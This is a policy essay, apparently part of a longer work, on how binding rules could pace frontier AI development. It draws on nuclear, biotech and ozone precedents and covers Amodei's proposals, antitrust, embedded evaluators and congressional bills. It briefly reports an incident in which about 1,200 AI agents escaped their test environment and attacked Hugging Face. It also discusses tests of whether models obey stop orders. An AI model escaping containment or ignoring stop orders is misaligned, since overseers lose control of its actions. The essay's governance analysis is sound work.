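A coalition of employees may be able to hold its members' companies to their safety promises, but a rival whose staff never joined can carry on as before. Slowing that rival requires a rule that binds it, and somebody has to write the rule, get it passed and check that companies obey it.

Researchers can do much of this governance work. They can publish evidence of how models misbehave, help a legislator's staff draft a bill, lobby for it and testify at hearings. They can also test models for an independent evaluator, or organise colleagues to join them in any of this. Much of this work needs technical knowledge. A law against "dangerous training runs" is useless until someone defines the term in a way a court can apply, and a legislator who has never trained a model will struggle to spot a loophole in a company's proposed definition.

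### How a rule changes the payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma between two companies, racing earns each company 1 more than holding back, whatever the other does. Staff who refuse to work may slow one company, but both companies can still gain by racing. A fine can remove that gain. If racing carries a fine of 2, a company whose rival holds back gets 2 by racing and 3 by holding back. A company whose rival races gets 0 by racing and 1 by holding back. Each company then does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

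A company will also consider how likely it is to be caught. If a regulator detects racing with probability q and imposes a fine F, the fine is a deterrent only when

q × F > 1.

A regulator that catches half of all violations needs a fine, F, worth more than 2, and one that catches a tenth needs a fine worth more than 10. Legislators can raise F, but the detection rate, q, depends on people who can tell from a company's records whether it is racing. In an assurance game, such people might be enough without any fine, because each company would hold back if it could see that the other was holding back too.

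Fines will not deter a company that expects superintelligence to make it immensely rich or put it beyond the reach of courts. A law would therefore also need to let the government block a dangerous training run before it starts.

### The atomic scientists

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a report on the political consequences of the bomb. They asked the government to demonstrate the weapon on a desert or a barren island, in front of representatives of the Allied nations, instead of using it on Japan without warning. They were worried mainly about the arms race that would follow. They thought Soviet scientists could build a bomb within a few years, and that a country that had launched a surprise attack with one would find it hard to persuade others to accept international control.

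Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Four physicists with better access to the committee, including Robert Oppenheimer, then advised that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. Szilard sent his July petition through official channels, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August, a week after the air force had received its orders to drop the bomb.

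Because the project was secret, the scientists could appeal only to officials, most of whom had made up their minds. They also appealed very late, since the government had already spent three years and about two billion dollars on the bomb by the time Franck's committee met.

After Hiroshima, scientists from the wartime laboratories could speak in public. In October 1945, Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which would have let serving military officers run a new atomic energy commission and set long prison sentences for scientists who broke secrecy rules. The scientists formed a federation, opened an office in Washington and briefed legislators and reporters. They opposed the bill and then supported a rival one by Senator Brien McMahon. Truman signed McMahon's bill in August 1946, and a civilian commission took over the programme from the army the following January.

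The scientists had an unusually attentive audience because Congress had to pass some law on atomic energy and hardly anyone outside the laboratories understood the subject. They also had a particular bill to support, but they were not asking the United States to give up anything a rival could exploit. The campaign put a civilian commission in charge of the programme but did not slow the arms race. The commission went on making bombs, and the American stockpile grew from about nine in 1946 to about 300 in 1950.

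The Baruch Plan of 1946 was meant to stop that race. It grew out of a government report, largely Oppenheimer's work, that proposed an international authority to own or control every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first.

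Each government was asking the other to take the greater risk. An American leader could fear that the Soviets would build bombs in secret after the United States had disarmed. Stalin, whose scientists were already working on a bomb, could fear that inspectors would stop their work while the Americans kept their own bombs. The plan had no chance without Soviet support, and the Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted for it that December. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

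### Biologists who stopped first

In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The experiments would have given bacteria either new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours. The letter also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider guidelines.

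As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the moratorium for the seven months until the meeting at Asilomar, California. The roughly 140 attendees agreed that most experiments could resume under precautions that matched the risk, and that the most dangerous should wait. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They bound only researchers with NIH money, though companies largely followed them.

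Several of the letter's signers wanted to do such experiments themselves. Berg had already put off his own plan to insert DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. The signers asked for a short delay, in a field where few laboratories had the skills to do the experiments and one funder could punish most of those that ignored the request.

The warning about mirror life followed a similar pattern. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise molecules of the ordinary form. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the 38, had given up her own plan to build a mirror cell.

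In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, but the recommendation is not binding. Few scientists defend building a mirror cell, so the dispute has shifted to how close to one researchers may get. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure cells use to make proteins, could help chemists produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly. But it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell.

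### How much weak rivalry explains

Frontier AI companies have far more to lose by stopping than Berg and Adamala did, because nobody was about to make money from the experiments they gave up. Genentech, the first major company to exploit recombinant DNA, was not founded until April 1976, and the mirror life group thought a mirror cell was probably at least a decade away. The part of the mirror life work that scientists still argue about is the mirror ribosome, which does have commercial uses.

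But weak commercial rivalry cannot fully explain why some campaigns succeeded, because there was no market for atomic bombs either, and the Franck Report and the Baruch Plan both failed. In the successful campaigns, nobody could gain much by ignoring the rule while others kept to it, whereas a Soviet government with a secret bomb would have gained a great deal.

Binding rules are possible even in fiercely competitive industries. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted limits for years. In 1986 it began to support international limits, partly because it expected regulation anyway and could sell substitutes. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol the next year. A rule for every producer suited DuPont better than a rule for American producers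 alone, and frontier AI companies could reason the same way. They have no obvious substitute to sell, though a less capable model that customers can trust might come close.

### What the July letter asks for

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of frontier AI companies published in July 2026, asks only that the American government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask any company to slow down now, propose a speed limit or mention extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thinks these omissions were wise because they allowed people who disagreed about the size of the danger, or about when to act, to sign the same letter.

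The letter's website lists 1,171 signatories, and Mowshowitz gives 1,224 for the day after publication. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Mowshowitz quotes an early count, based on each company's staff on LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. Its absence is a weakness because every company in the race has to hold back, and the letter gives Anthropic little reason to trust that the rival it probably trusts least will do so.

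John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In an assurance game, common knowledge can matter more than the opinion itself, because a company that privately wants to slow down gains little unless its rivals know it wants to.

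The signatures are good evidence of what people at these companies think, but weak evidence of what they would give up. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees did not defy them by signing it.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his own plan on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind since the calls for a pause in 2023 because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the legal problems, reports that about 1,200 AI agents escaped their test environment in that incident. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend it on alignment.

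His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast capabilities grow, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, that allow for the risk of secret cheating.

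Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. For the second, NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei suggests checkpoints. If a model reached a set level of capability, the company would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. For example, a model that could break into computer systems by itself might have to pass a test of whether it obeys an order to stop.

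At the end of November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei outlined a proposed law. One of its five principles would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

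The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait almost laughably short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. At 60 to 90 days each, they would add 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two that Amodei says he wants. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

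### The antitrust obstacle

The Sherman Act of 1890, an American antitrust law, could stop rival companies from agreeing to slow down. It forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably, and courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their purpose. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow down as a restriction of output, which would probably make it illegal even if the companies had a good safety reason. An agreement to fund safety research together, while each company decides its own timetable, would carry much less legal risk.

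On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's public reply as an acceptance. Amodei had written that some of these talks would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs use both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

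Officials doubt that the companies need an exemption from antitrust law. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad one. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. That is reassuring for companies that want to warn each other about a security flaw, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop AI. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes the same point about the government's 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, which officials have offered as a model.

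A law that limits the pace of AI development would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since obeying a law is not conspiring with competitors. American courts also generally allow competitors to lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition. Companies therefore have a reason to put more effort into legislation and less into private pacts, and employees have a good answer to a manager who says the company can do nothing.

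### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside evaluators access. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI (2026) announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR and three other organisations, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask the organisations to delay publication.

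The public has already learned something from these arrangements that it would not otherwise have known, because METR based its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration on internal data. However, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that both companies have trade secrets to protect, so neither has given evaluators the full access that "employee-like" suggests.

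Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators, arguing that if they earn a fifth of what the company's employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the company's investors pay them well, they will depend on its success. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

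A law could fix some of this by making access compulsory, paying evaluators from a levy on all frontier companies and barring them from working for a company they had recently examined. It could also give someone the power to act on what evaluators find. At present, an evaluator who discovers that a company is racing can publish that finding unless the company redacts it, but cannot make the company stop.

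### The Security Council

On 23 September, France convened the UN Security Council to hear from Amodei, Altman, Bengio and the head of Hugging Face. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing whether people could lose control of a model. Altman told the council that companies in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

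The American government refused to pause AI or to constrain it with new global structures. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to do either (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke in favour of closer cooperation (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Britain said it would put AI at the centre of next year's G20 meetings.

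Amodei's proposals are far more modest than Baruch's, which would have put a whole industry under international ownership. The United States and China have since pursued something smaller still, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards it in his November essay. A hotline doesn't require either country to give anything up, so it cannot slow the race, but it may help each side judge whether the other is honest. Washington and Moscow agreed on their own hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting both agreements, so the hotline did not necessarily make the treaty possible.

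### Congress after the November elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll asked about AI and data centres together, so we can't tell how many of those voters were thinking of superintelligence and how many were thinking of their electricity bills.

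President Trump can veto any bill. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. A campaigner who wants a law before 2029 therefore has to persuade Republicans or the president.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on frontier AI were under consideration by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

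| Bill | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence before any release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. It is the only one that directly addresses the pace of AI development, and it would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The bill is still a discussion draft, but it is also the only one with a Republican sponsor. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that legislators have not agreed which ideas to put in a final law or whether it should override state laws.

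Coordination between the companies has moved faster but is not binding. OpenAI's policy chief said in mid-September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies that signed September's White House accord agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have board committees review their compliance by the end of January.

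On 30 November, several of them called for limits again. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, sets out their proposals. Amodei wants a waiting period between successive models. Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman want a shared limit on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with proof of safeguards before each new threshold. The companies agree that they need a rule but not on which one. To choose between them, legislators will need advice from people who understand both proposals and own shares in neither company.

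### Whether companies should write the rules

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but he objects to letting the industry shape its own regulation. Amodei's proposals would require rivals to adopt practices that Anthropic already has, and Karpf expects Anthropic to revise them whenever they get in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, says that large companies can easily absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while small ones cannot.

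Amodei has partly answered this. In November he wrote that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to shut out competitors would be unlikely to ask for either. Legislators can answer Sacks by applying the rules only to models above a high capability threshold, so that a small firm adapting a modest model for hospitals would not have to hire an auditor.

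Karpf and Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, prefer tougher enforcement of existing law. Lawsuits and fines can make a company pay for a data breach, but they are a poor defence against extinction because no court or defendant would remain afterwards.

It would also be hard to accuse an academic of protecting her market share when she helps draft a speed limit. But Karpf's argument does show that employees should not treat their company's lobbying as their own political work. An Anthropic researcher who wants a law should ask whether she would still support its details if OpenAI had written them.

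### "Go ahead"

When Amodei called for pacing, Sacks replied that the companies should do it themselves. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman that they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He said he would support a slowdown if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but that if they did nothing, people would know they had only wanted favourable regulation.

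Sacks is right that a company can do more alone than its executives often imply. Anthropic did not need a new law to wait 14 days or to delay a training run. A company with a comfortable lead could wait longer, and Sacks points out that both companies say their lead is growing.

But Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it". The Sherman Act restricts such agreements between competitors, and the four consumers filed their lawsuit five days later. Each company could avoid the legal problem by slowing down separately, but then neither would have any assurance that the other would slow down too. His advice works best for a company that would gain by holding back alone, and the fear that no company would gain this way drives the race.

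### Whether China would follow

Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the most dangerous systems might come from somewhere else a little later.

How long a delay the United States can accept depends on the size of its lead. Suppose American companies are five months ahead and build two new generations of models a year. A 75-day wait for each generation could delay them by up to five months over a year, which would erase their lead if Chinese companies kept their present speed. A 14-day wait would set them back less than one month.

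The United States would probably lose less of its lead than that, because Chinese developers train partly on the outputs of American models, so a slower frontier would slow them too. Amodei wants to combine pacing with stricter export controls on advanced chips. These would protect the lead but might also make China less willing to cooperate, as demands for inspection did with the Soviet Union in 1946. If losing control of a superintelligent system would kill people in China as surely as in America, the Chinese government has its own reason to want a limit. A sensible American law would let the regulator adjust the waiting period as it learned more about Chinese progress.

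### Whether rules would come in time

The NIH issued its guidelines 23 months after Berg's letter. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. The atomic scientists' campaign took only 10 months, but Congress already had a bill before it when they began.

Bengio doubts that governments will regulate AI in time, and the SAFE AI Act is an example of the problem. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, and Todd's extrapolation has AI doing nearly all of Anthropic's research by a year before then. However, the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately after the bill became law. Researchers who help write such a bill could do a lot of good by making the dull but urgent parts, such as reporting incidents and giving evaluators access, take effect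 first.

Bengio himself still urges governments to set binding international rules. Yeni Safak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him telling the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" but the result of choices the companies made. A law that may come too late is still worth working for, unless the same effort would do more good elsewhere. But doubt about its timing undermines a plan to keep building at full speed until it arrives.

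### Rules as an excuse

Calling for regulation can make it easier to keep building advanced AI. A company that says only a law can stop the race has given a reason not to stop until one passes, and if none ever does, it can blame Congress. An employee can do the same by signing a letter that calls for regulation and then continuing to train larger models.

A researcher can sincerely call for rules that bind every competitor while she keeps building advanced AI, but campaigning for a law does not excuse her if she believes that her own work endangers people.

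One way to tell whether people are campaigning for a rule or using its absence as an excuse is to look at what they sacrifice for it. Anthropic asks for a rule requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days but holds itself to 14. This is understandable, since it alone would be at a disadvantage if it waited longer. It could narrow the gap by spending serious money on lobbying for the bill and by opposing any amendment that favoured its own products. An employee could give four hours a week to the campaign. She could also add a deadline to her red lines so that she doesn't wait indefinitely for a law, for example by deciding to leave capability work if Congress has passed nothing by the end of 2027.

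### Whether it helps to have stopped

Berg and Adamala had themselves given up the work they asked other scientists to give up, so nobody could accuse them of trying to hold back their rivals while they got ahead. Sacks makes roughly that accusation against Amodei. A researcher who has left an AI company and sold her shares has the same advantage as Berg and Adamala. If she tells a Senate committee that the industry needs rules, senators can consider whether she is right without first working out what she stands to gain, as they would have to with an executive.

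But quitting doesn't make a person well informed. The atomic scientists impressed Congress because they had built the bomb. Many of them still worked in the laboratories when they began to lobby, and Rotblat, who had left before the bomb worked, could not have told a senator much about how it performed. Current employees can describe what the latest model did, which Coxon no longer can. They also have something to lose when they criticise their own company, so their warnings can be as credible as those of people who have left.

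How much a speaker's record matters depends on what she is claiming. If she says that a model escaped from its test environment, a committee can confirm it from the logs, so it makes little difference who pays her. But nobody can check a claim that a 60-day wait would be long enough, or that the danger is closer to 10% than to 0.38%, so listeners have to rely on her judgement. Money and loyalty distort such judgements most, so a committee has good reason to ask current employees for the facts, and to ask people without a stake in the companies how much risk those facts imply. An evaluator such as Benton may be able to answer both questions.
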